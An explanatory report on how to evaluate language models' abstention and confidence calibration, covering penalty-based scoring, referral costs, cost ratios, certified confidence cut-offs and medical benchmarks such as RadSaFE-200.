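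This is good evidence for penalizing wrong answers, but weaker evidence for stating the penalty in the prompt. The middle column shows that the safeguard raises scores under a penalty of 1 even when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. The paper also reports that the safeguard helps when the prompt states that there is no penalty, but in that test the model followed a different procedure, picking the better of its two answers and never abstaining. Without the safeguard, stating the penalty raised scores, most of all for Grok 4. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

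Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers may still guess when a patient types a question without one. For a medical product, it therefore seems better, at least for the main result, to test with the product's real prompt and apply the penalty only in the scoring.

The thresholds are also arbitrary, as they acknowledge. They would ideally tie the penalty to real harm, but harm depends on the question, the application and the user, so they consider it impractical to work out for a general benchmark. This is a fair defence for a leaderboard, but a weaker one for a hospital, which has one application and a known group of patients.

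Another objection is that real replies don't fit into three categories. A reply such as "probably pneumonia, but rule out an embolism first" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention, and its value depends on what the clinician does next. Kalai and colleagues call their own three-category scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than a false dichotomy.

A single penalty also checks only which side of one threshold the model's confidence falls on, a problem that more detailed categories would not solve. At a penalty of 4, a model gets the same score whether it states 85% or 99% confidence in its best answers. Penalties therefore can't replace the calibration measures, and an evaluator learns more by using several penalties.

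### When abstaining has a cost

A score of 0 for an abstention assumes that passing the case on is free. In a hospital it takes a specialist's time, and the patient waits. In a control room, an engineer has to read through the alarms while the fault continues. If each abstention costs c points, answering pays when

p > (λ − c)/(1 + λ)

The cost c should cover only the referral. An abstention already scores 0 instead of the point for a correct answer, so including that lost point in c would count it twice.

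With a penalty of 9, the best policy for the 100 diagnoses changes completely as c rises:

| Cost of an abstention | Threshold | Answer all 100 | Answer only the 60 at 95% | Abstain on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −170 | −30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85% | −170 | −50 | −50 |
| 1 | 80% | −170 | −70 | −100 |
| 5 | 40% | −170 | −230 | −500 |

When there is no penalty for abstaining, the model should answer nothing. When the penalty is 1 point, it should answer the 60 cases in which it is most confident, and when the penalty is 5 points, it should answer every case.

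What happens after the referral matters too. If the specialist is right with probability q, the referral has an expected score of q − (1 − q)λ − c, and the model should answer only when

p > q − c/(1 + λ)

If referring a case deducts no points, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than the specialist. If the specialist is right 95% of the time, the penalty λ for a wrong answer is 9 points and a referral deducts 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 85% likely to be right. Scoring every abstention as 0, with no deduction for referral, amounts to assuming that the specialist is right exactly λ/(1 + λ) of the time, which may be far from the accuracy of the people who would take the case.

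### A different cost for each question

A wrong answer to a practice algebra problem matters less than a wrong drug dose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own error cost L. Half the questions come from 17 existing datasets and have answers. The other half should be refused, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A correct answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and refusing an answerable question loses 2 points.

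To set the costs, language models compared questions four at a time and picked the ones where an error would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on the answer. A statistical model turned these choices into a single scale from 0.07 to 105.

Comparisons of this kind give only relative costs, so Lei and colleagues had to choose the overall level. They set the median cost at 2, citing research in which people weighed monetary losses about twice as heavily as gains. At that cost, the formula for costly abstentions gives a threshold of (2 − 2)/(1 + 2) = 0, so a model should answer any question it knows to be answerable, however unsure it is of the answer. At the highest cost, the threshold is 97%.

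They tested 20 models, with an instruction that allowed refusal and with extended reasoning switched off. These five show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct refusals | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
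| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of all 20 models on answerable questions, but it answered so many unanswerable ones that it lost more than it gained. Its advantage was in subjects where errors carry a small penalty. Lei and colleagues also tested four models with and without reasoning. In all four, reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but reduced correct refusals. The utility score rose slightly or hardly changed for three of them and fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5.

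The utility score comes from ranking a model's responses, replacing the lowest-ranked with abstentions at every possible cut-off, and averaging the results on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In the main comparison, the ranking used only whether the model had answered or refused, so those results don't test the model's confidence. On a subset of 3,000 questions, ranking by stated confidence raised the score of all five models tested, by 0.03 to 0.07. Ranking by agreement among five runs either barely raised the score or lowered it, though Lei and colleagues tried this on only two small models.

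The cost of 2 for a needless refusal is also a choice. The ranking of models hardly changed for costs between 0.5 and 4, began to shift more clearly at 8, and changed substantially from 16 upward. Raising the cost favours models that attempt more questions over cautious ones.

Twenty-five master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their severity ranking correlated at 0.71 with the language models' ranking. This supports using the costs to compare models in general, but it is little evidence of how much harm a wrong dose would do on a particular ward.

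### Missed dangers and false alarms

The penalty λ weighs an error against an abstention. λ is the same for every error, but sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is far worse than giving a healthy patient an unnecessary test. Accounting for this difference requires a separate threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980.

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who does not. If p is now the probability of disease, treatment has an expected gain of pB − (1 − p)H. A doctor should therefore treat when

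p > H/(H + B)

If a missed case is as bad as seven false alarms, B is 7 and H is 1, and the doctor should act whenever the probability of disease is above 1/8, or 12.5%. One medical triage benchmark uses the same ratio.

If missing a disease is seven times as harmful as a false alarm, doing nothing is the better choice only when the probability of "no disease" is above 87.5%, so a probability of "disease" above 12.5% is enough to justify treatment. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in "no disease" for a group of patients and is right for 85% of them. Based on the stated confidence, the expected harm of doing nothing equals 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 false alarms per patient. The actual harm is 0.15 × 7 = 1.05, compared with 0.85 for treating everyone in the group. The same 10 points of over-confidence in "disease" would not change the decision, because 95% and 85% are both far above 12.5%. An evaluator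 should therefore report calibration separately for reassuring answers and for warnings. The same arithmetic applies to a grid operator deciding whether an alarm justifies sending a crew to a transformer.

A third option is to refer the patient. If referral always gives the correct diagnosis and costs half as much as a false alarm, it has the lowest expected cost when the probability of disease is between 7% and 50%. Below that range the doctor should do nothing, and above it she should treat. If referral costs 0.8 times as much as a false alarm, the range shrinks to between 11% and 20%, and above 0.875 times, referral is never the best choice.

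When nobody is available to take a case the model is unsure about, an automated system can fall back on a cautious action, such as blocking a message that might be harmful. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) study such systems in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*. If the model were perfectly calibrated, allowing only messages whose predicted probability of harm is below the acceptable rate, say 15%, would keep harmful messages to at most 15% of those allowed. Across six datasets on content moderation, safety and document search, simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the acceptable rate in about half the settings. A method that accepted a threshold only after a statistical test on separate labelled cases exceeded it in 7.8% of settings.

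### Whether models use a stated cost ratio

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply a cost ratio given in the prompt. They used data from 768 women, some of whom developed diabetes within five years. Four models rated each woman's risk as high or low. Each prompt gave one of 11 cost ratios, in one of three wordings. The ratios ranged from a miss costing 20 times as much as a false alarm to a false alarm costing 20 times as much as a miss.

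A model's answers should shift towards "high" as the penalty for a miss rises and towards "low" as the penalty for a false alarm rises. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both, namely the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, with the original wording. Both models failed with each paraphrase. When the prompt called a miss a given number of times "more serious" than an unnecessary alarm, Qwen-2.5-32B's answers shifted towards "low" as the number rose. In most combinations, a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction whether it applied to misses or false alarms.

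Liu and colleagues could read both the patient's risk and the direction of the cost ratio from the models' internal activations, but the models mostly failed to combine the two. The study covers one dataset and older models that gave a one-word rating without reasoning first, so current reasoning models may do better. Until somebody shows that they do, it seems safer to get a probability from the model, check its calibration and apply the threshold outside the model.

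### Who should set the ratio

As Liu and colleagues point out, any model that gives a recommendation has a default trade-off between misses and false alarms, so leaving the costs out of the prompt means accepting that default. Without a stated cost ratio, all four of their models leaned towards "high", but by different amounts. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 93% of the women who developed diabetes and 53% of those who did not. Qwen-2.5-7B flagged 98% and 72%, respectively.

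Which of these is better depends on the ratio. The table gives the total cost, measured in false alarms, for 100 patients, 35 of whom will develop diabetes.

| Cost of a miss | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 37 | 48 | 65 |
| 7 false alarms | 52 | 52 | 65 |
| 20 false alarms | 83 | 61 | 65 |

Llama is clearly better at a ratio of 1. The two models are equal at 7, and at 20 Llama is worse than flagging every patient without a model. If only one row is reported, the choice of ratio therefore determines which model looks better.

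The people who bear the consequences, or somebody accountable to them, should set the costs of wrong answers and abstentions, rather than the model's developer or evaluator. For a decision about one person's treatment, this is mainly the patient, whose view may differ from the doctor's. In a triage queue, one patient's false alarm takes up time that another patient needs, so the hospital has to set a policy for everyone. On a power grid, the operator should set the costs within the regulator's reliability rules, basing them partly on the cost of reserve capacity.

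An evaluator can still help clinicians and patients decide how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary scan. The evaluator can ask how many healthy people they would send for an unnecessary scan to avoid missing one cancer, or ask at what probability of cancer, t, they would order the scan and convert the answer into a ratio of (1 − t)/t. One person's answers to the two questions can be inconsistent. For example, someone who answers "seven" to the first and "5%" to the second has given ratios of 7 and 19. People will also disagree with each other, so the evaluator should report a range.

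The evaluator should fix that range of penalties before seeing any results and report scores across it, as Kalai and colleagues do with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Higher penalties require more cases because each error changes the score more. Nine errors in 60 confident answers are compatible with a true error rate of 8% to 26%. Those rates would give scores from about −18 to 36 at a penalty of 4, where the model scored 15, and from about −97 to 11 at a penalty of 9, where it scored −30. A hospital with a penalty that high would need to test many more confident answers to find out whether the model should give confident answers at all.

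## Testing whether a model abstains when it should

Once a hospital has decided how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with a referral, it still has to check whether a model refers the right cases, which the abstention rate doesn't show. In the invented set of 100 diagnoses, 27 were wrong. Suppose one model abstains on 40 of the 100 at random and another abstains on the 40 with a stated confidence of 75% or less. The first withholds about 11 errors and 29 correct diagnoses, so 27% of its remaining answers are wrong. The second withholds 18 errors and 22 correct diagnoses, so only 15% of its remaining answers are wrong.

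To measure this difference, an evaluator has to know what the model would have answered. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use a two-stage test. The model first answers or abstains, and after each abstention a second prompt makes it give its best guess. Every question then has an answer that the evaluator can mark, and one number describes how well the abstentions fall on errors:

J = share of wrong answers withheld − share of correct answers withheld

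J is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no correct one. It is about 0 if the model abstains at random, and exactly 0 if it abstains on everything. The second model above has J = 18/27 − 22/73 = 0.37.

Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain and gave them PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% of the questions, and its J was 0.006. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and got 22% of those wrong, compared with 53% when it answered nearly everything. Its J was only 0.35 because it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. These J values are approximate, because a guess made after "I don't know" may differ from the answer the model would have given at first.

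Evaluators test abstention in three main ways. They state a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and vary it, remove something so that no answer is justified, or collect an answer and a confidence for every case and set the cut-off for abstaining themselves.

### Announcing a penalty

The evaluator takes questions with known answers and allows "I don't know" as a reply. The evaluator states the points in the prompt, for example 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −25 for a wrong answer, and runs the same questions at several penalties and once with no penalty. At a penalty of λ, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), the threshold from the previous section, so it should abstain more often as the penalty rises. If it declines a question at one penalty, it should also decline that question at every higher penalty.

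Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran this test on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. Each model answered 1,273 medical exam questions with no penalty and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. No model abstained in any of the about 70,000 replies. The models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong, and raising the penalty hardly changed these error rates.

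Never abstaining is reasonable for an accurate model at a penalty of 1, but not at 100, where a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident. Mohamadi and colleagues write that every model scores below zero at penalties of 5 and above. This doesn't fit the error rates they report, since a model that gets 6% wrong would score 0.94 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.64 per question. At a penalty of 25 it would score −0.56, so at that penalty all 11 models would have done better to abstain on every question.

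Some of the same models do abstain on other questions. On 448 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. In one arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then answered anyway and was wrong.

Training with the penalty has a much larger effect than announcing it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. The version trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.8% of problems wrong, compared with 11.4% for the version trained with none. It abstained on 34% of problems and got 63% right, compared with 88% for the other version, so roughly three in four abstentions replaced a correct answer. The abstention rate alone does not measure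 this loss. When both versions were scored with a penalty of 10, the one trained with the penalty still did better, averaging 0.35 per question compared with −0.26.

### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

A model that never abstains may not be responding to the penalty for wrong answers, or it may be so over-confident that it puts every answer above the threshold. An evaluator can tell which by also asking the model for its confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for penalties from 0.1 to 100 on three general benchmarks. Neither stated confidence nor the abstention rate changed much as the penalty rose.

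Their regret measure is the expected score that a model gives up by not following its own stated confidence c:

regret = (1 + λ) × |c − λ/(1 + λ)|

Regret is above zero only when the model answers with confidence below the threshold or abstains with confidence above it. Suppose the penalty λ is 9, so the threshold is 90%, and a model answers with a stated confidence of 70%. The expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, whereas abstaining would have scored 0. The regret is therefore 2, which equals (1 + λ) × 0.2, where 0.2 is the gap between the threshold and the stated confidence. Dividing regret by 1 + λ makes results at different penalties comparable, so the normalised regret here is 0.2.

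The table shows results for three of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The last two columns give the score, also adjusted for the size of the penalty. The first of these uses the model's own decisions about whether to answer, and the second uses an outside rule that has it answer only when its stated confidence reaches the threshold.

| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Normalised regret | Own decisions | Outside rule |
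|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 0.82 | 0.025 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 0.084 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 0.368 | −0.69 | −0.004 |

Qwen3-Next has the lowest regret of the ten models even though it is badly over-confident, because its stated confidence is so high that answering nearly every question is almost consistent with it. GPT-5-nano has the highest regret because it answers even when its stated confidence is low. Low regret therefore does not show that a model is safe, and evaluators should report it only alongside a calibration measure.

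The outside rule improved the score of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information they didn't use when deciding whether to answer. But every score stayed below zero, and abstaining on every question would still have been better. The models were over-confident, so too many of their wrong answers had stated confidence above the threshold.

### Which part of the prompt changes abstention

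Zong and colleagues also varied the points for abstaining, which are zero in the two studies above. With a reward γ for abstaining, the threshold for answering becomes (λ + γ)/(1 + λ). The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, with the share of questions answered calculated from the other rates in the paper.

| Points for correct, wrong, abstaining | Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that are wrong |
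|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| 1, −1, 40 | never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold changed almost nothing, while raising the reward for abstaining had a clear but still far too small effect. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the best policy was to abstain on every question, yet the model answered more than 40% of them.

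Some prompts tell a model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that an effect of such a prompt's wording is easy to mistake for an effect of the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold set at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt, they abstained on 91%.

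The 91% alone does not show that the models were following the rule. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line in place and by 5.5 points without it. The models were also inconsistent, declining at one threshold but answering at a stricter one on up to 40% of questions, depending on the model.

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold has little room to abstain more, so Moon tested four other open models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions under the same line. Their rates rose by at most 3.4 points as the threshold rose. Moon also told the 12 models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. Their decisions scored 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it.

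| Study | Models | Questions | Effect of a higher penalty or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medical, mathematics, science | None on medical questions, some on science |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini | Expert, science, mathematics | Almost none |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini in the test of extreme points | Short facts, many obscure | Almost none |
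| Moon | 12 versions of four open models, plus others up to 32 billion parameters | Short facts | Almost none, or slightly fewer abstentions |

In these studies, putting a number in the prompt was a poor way to control when a model abstains. Most of the models tested were small or older, and only one study reports this test on medical questions. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, as Moon notes, but still not enough. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator can show that only by varying the penalty.

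### Removing information or the correct option

Another test alters questions so that abstaining is the right answer. The evaluator can replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with one such as "insufficient information". Any other choice is then an error. Alternatively, the evaluator can delete the decisive fact from the question, such as the biopsy result in a patient's history or the relay reading that identifies a faulty line.

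*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams in two settings. The first setting left the questions intact and added a warning, ranging from a mild note that some details may be incomplete to a strong one that the information may be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Accuracy barely changed, and confidence fell only slightly. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 80.9% with no warning to 79.8% with the strongest, while its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.6%.

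They interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings were false. Nothing was missing from the questions, so a model that stayed confident was arguably right. Confident errors became less common in some models. Under the strongest warning, they fell from 18% to 13% of all answers for GPT-4o and from 25% to 16% for GPT-4o-mini.

The second setting, in which they removed the correct option, is more informative:

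| Model | Abstained | Wrong with confidence above 80% | Share of its wrong answers above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 23% |

Llama-3-8B abstained least, on 15.6% of questions. It is not in the table because its published figures conflict, with confident errors at 82.8% of its answers but all errors at only 79.8%.

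A test of abstention should also record the model's confidence. GPT-4o did twice as well as GPT-5 on abstention, but GPT-5's confidence was more useful for finding wrong answers. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69% when the correct option was removed, and a clinician who checked every answer given with 80% confidence or less would catch about three quarters of its wrong answers, compared with less than a third of GPT-4o's.

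The design has two weaknesses. First, the replacement option reads "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", but the question still includes all the patient's details. A model that would have chosen the missing answer cannot reply "none of these", so the setting tests whether a model detects a missing option more than whether it detects missing evidence. Second, the study does not report results for intact questions with the same abstention option. A model that always chose that option would score 100% here despite being useless. UtilityBench avoids this problem because half of its questions have answers.

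### The risk-coverage curve

If models don't abstain well by themselves, the evaluator can make the decision for them. The model answers every question and gives a confidence. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time, calculating the coverage and the error rate among the accepted answers after each step. Here are five invented diagnoses:

| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage so far | Error rate so far |
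|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 90% | no | 60% | 33% |
| 70% | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | no | 100% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. The area under it is approximately the average of the five error rates, (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40)/5 = 0.20, and lower is better. Putting both errors last would give 0.13, the lowest possible area with two of five answers wrong. A random order would give 0.40 on average. The area depends on accuracy as well as order, so a low value may only mean that the questions were easy.

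The area can also hide the part of the curve that matters most. A hospital that tolerates few errors needs to know what share of cases the model can answer at, for example, a 10% error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports this for Qwen-7B on a set of science questions. The model could answer 0.9% of the questions at that error rate when its confidence was based on the average log-probability of the answer, and 46.3% when its confidence came from checking its own answer. The improvement was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

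A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives one point instead of a curve of error rate against the share of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a fair way to compare such a model with a confidence ranking, in which the evaluator moves the ranking's cut-off until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates. Zong and colleagues use this method to test their full prompt, which asks for a confidence, states a reward for abstaining and lists principles such as telling the truth. They report that J was 28.7% higher on average with the prompt than with a ranking by stated confidence. That average depends heavily on Llama-3-8B, whose J was 78% higher, while GPT-5 mini's J was 8% lower.

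### Certifying a cut-off

A confidence cut-off that keeps the error rate below 20% on the evaluator's own cases may not do so on new ones, because the evaluator chose it to fit those cases. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested cut-offs chosen this way on questions about medical images. The error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 tests. With a fixed cut-off of 80% confidence, which needs no labelled cases, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 tests.

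A method called Learn-then-Test adds a safety margin. The evaluator lists candidate cut-offs before looking at the labels. For each one, the evaluator counts the n labelled cases above it and the E errors among them, then calculates

p = probability of E or fewer errors in n cases, if the true error rate were α

where α is the highest error rate the hospital will tolerate. A small p means that the true rate is probably lower than α. With 100 candidates and an overall 5% risk of a false certificate, p has to be below 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The evaluator keeps the cut-off that passes and answers the most cases.

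Even a model that makes no errors above the cut-off needs 35 cases above it to certify an error rate of at most 20%, 73 for 10% and 149 for 5%. Each error raises the number of cases needed.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied this method, with slightly different statistical bounds, to nine confidence measures on five open-weight models. With one cut-off for all five models and a tolerance of 20%, the best measure certified 11.5% of answers on SLAKE, a dataset of X-rays and scans. No measure certified any answers on PATH-VQA, which contains pathology images. No shared cut-off passed at a tolerance of 10% on any dataset, and no cut-off of any kind passed at 5%.

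A hospital would normally use one model, and the results for single models are better. For each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE, the best measure certified 48% to 55% of the answers at the 20% tolerance. That tolerance still allows one in five certified answers to be wrong, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their tolerances illustrative, not clinical.

Good calibration didn't guarantee a useful cut-off. The confidence measure with the lowest calibration error (ECE) on SLAKE, 0.03, certified 7.6% of answers, while two simple measures based on token probabilities certified 11.5%. On another dataset, two measures had nearly the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but one certified 2.1% of answers and the other 7.1%. A useful cut-off depends on having few errors among the most confident answers, but ECE and AUROC both average over all answers.

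A hospital can also use its labelled cases to retrain the confidence measure. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, retraining on half of them raised the share of answers certified across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. But retraining leaves fewer cases for certifying the cut-off, which can lower the share certified. For one strong model with 500 labelled questions, splitting them between the two uses certified only 5.1% of answers, compared with 48.7% when all of them were used for the cut-off.

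### Unanimous answers that are wrong

A cut-off on sampling agreement, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, cannot separate wrong answers from correct ones when all the runs agree. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each question of a US medical exam set. All eight answers matched on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

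Comparing answers from different models catches only some errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports results for a panel of four models from different families. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on mathematics problems, but only 77% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 70% on a broad professional exam. The models make some of the same errors, so their answers are not independent evidence.

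*Unanimously Wrong* proposes two further checks for unanimous answers. The first measures whether the eight explanations support each other, on the theory that a model with real knowledge gives the same reason each time. The second retrieves documents with arguments against the answer and asks the model again. In the second check, wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time and correct ones 3% to 6%, so a changed answer is some evidence of error, but most wrong answers did not change.

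With Learn-then-Test applied to the two checks at a tolerance of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. At these rates, across all 746 questions, it would withhold about 63 wrong answers and 270 correct ones, which gives a J of only about 0.21. The tolerance was also generous, since answering every unanimous question would have met it, with an error rate of 13.4%. A result at a 5% tolerance would be more useful to a hospital.

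### What a certificate assumes

The guarantee in *Unanimously Wrong* assumes that, within each group, such as questions with unanimous answers, the labelled and future questions come independently from the same population. It no longer applies if a hospital labels routine cases and then uses the model on referred ones, or if the provider updates the model. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits the error rate over many answers, not the probability of error for a single patient.

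Wrongly assuming that answers are independent can certify too many of them. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, five models answered each question, and assuming independence would have certified 26.9% of SLAKE answers for one measure instead of 6.0%. The looser cut-off exceeded the 20% tolerance on new questions. SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image, and the certificates cover new questions about the same images. When the researchers treated each image as one case, none of the nine original measures certified any answers.

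Abstention methods tuned on one set of questions can fail on another. Moon fitted a cut-off on one set of factual questions and applied it to a different set. At a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than abstaining on everything. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to show. On new questions from the same dataset, it raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate from 23% to 14.5%. On a different dataset, it also scored below a model that never answers. Both tests used short trivia-style questions. A move from exam questions to real patients is probably a bigger change, so a hospital needs labelled cases from its own wards before it relies on any cut-off.

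## Measuring over-confidence in medical diagnosis

A hospital that has not yet labelled its own cases has to start from public tests. Three medical tests from 2026 measure more than accuracy. RadSaFE-200 is a set of text questions about radiology that labels which wrong answers could harm a patient. RadLE 2.0 uses X-rays and scans, and models lose points for confident errors. MedSafe-Dx tests whether a model flags patients in danger. It doesn't score confidence, although its results are easy to mistake for a measure of it.

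### RadSaFE-200: harm labels for wrong answers

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* introduces RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 169 come from two earlier question sets, and a radiologist wrote the other 31 from case pages on Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The questions describe findings in words, without images.

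Before any model answered, the same radiologist labelled each of the 865 answer options by risk. An option is high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, a delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, "unsafe", applies to options that directly support a dangerous diagnosis or recommendation.

One question describes a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel beside the heart. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because each would change her treatment. The last option, an overlapping condition, would not change her treatment, so it is wrong but not high-risk. A third of all options are high-risk, and 138 of the 200 questions have at least one.

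An answer counts as dangerous over-confidence if it is wrong, its option is high-risk or unsafe, and its confidence is at least 0.80. Confidence here is the entropy score for sampling agreement, usually from 20 runs, with invalid replies as one extra category. If 19 of 20 runs agree on a four-option question,

H = −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.199

confidence = 1 − 0.199/ln 5 = 0.88

If the runs split 18 to 2, the confidence is 0.798, just under the 0.80 threshold. The threshold is therefore stricter than it looks, because meeting it on a four-option question requires 95% agreement.

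The threshold is easier to meet for models with fewer runs. To save computing time, the researchers ran two models five times per question and DeepSeek-R1 three times. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving the same wrong answer on each run. The chance that three runs all give that answer is 34%, but the chance that at least 19 out of 20 do is less than 1%. DeepSeek-R1's rate of dangerous over-confidence is therefore probably overstated relative to the other models' rates.

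The sampling temperature of 0.7 also raises agreement between runs. If a model answers directly and assigns 80% to one option and 20% to another, it will choose the first in about 88% of runs at that temperature. The researchers describe their confidence value as a measure of stability, not a probability of being correct.

### What happened when the models received evidence

The researchers tested 34 models under six conditions. In the simplest, the model received only the question. In another, it also received the radiologist's short explanation of why the correct answer was correct. A third condition added one distracting sentence to that explanation.

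The other three conditions used retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant text and places it before the question. Standard retrieval supplied passages from Radiopaedia. Agentic retrieval used a program that split the question into parts, searched for evidence on each option and wrote a report. The last condition filled the model's context window with retrieved text.

The last column of the table is dangerous over-confidence divided by high-risk errors. The ratio is approximate because high-risk errors come from a single run, while dangerous over-confidence comes from the majority answer of repeated runs.

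| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous over-confidence | Share of high-risk errors that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| Clinician-written evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |
| Same evidence with a distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |
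| Maximum retrieved text | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 57% |

Clinician-written evidence reduced dangerous over-confidence from 8.0% to 1.6%, and the rate fell in all 34 models. But the radiologist who wrote the evidence knew the correct answers. In one question, for example, the correct option is that patients normally take two anti-clotting drugs after an artery stent, and the evidence states that guidelines recommend those two drugs. The 1.6% rate is therefore close to the best that any evidence could achieve, as the researchers acknowledge, and a hospital's search program is unlikely to match it.

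The evidence prevented some errors but only slightly lowered the models' confidence in those that remained. Average confidence in high-risk errors was 87.8% without evidence and 85.4% with it, while confidence in correct answers rose from 94.9% to 98.5%.

Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval (78.1% against 76.0%), but its rate of dangerous over-confidence was also higher (8.0% against 5.7%). A hospital that compared the two systems on accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that more often makes high-risk errors with confidence. Most of the increase came from higher confidence, not from more high-risk errors. If the share of high-risk errors made with confidence had stayed at 59%, the small rise in high-risk errors would have brought dangerous over-confidence to 6.1%. A likely explanation is that every run reads the same finished report, so when the report points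 to the wrong answer, the runs agree on it.

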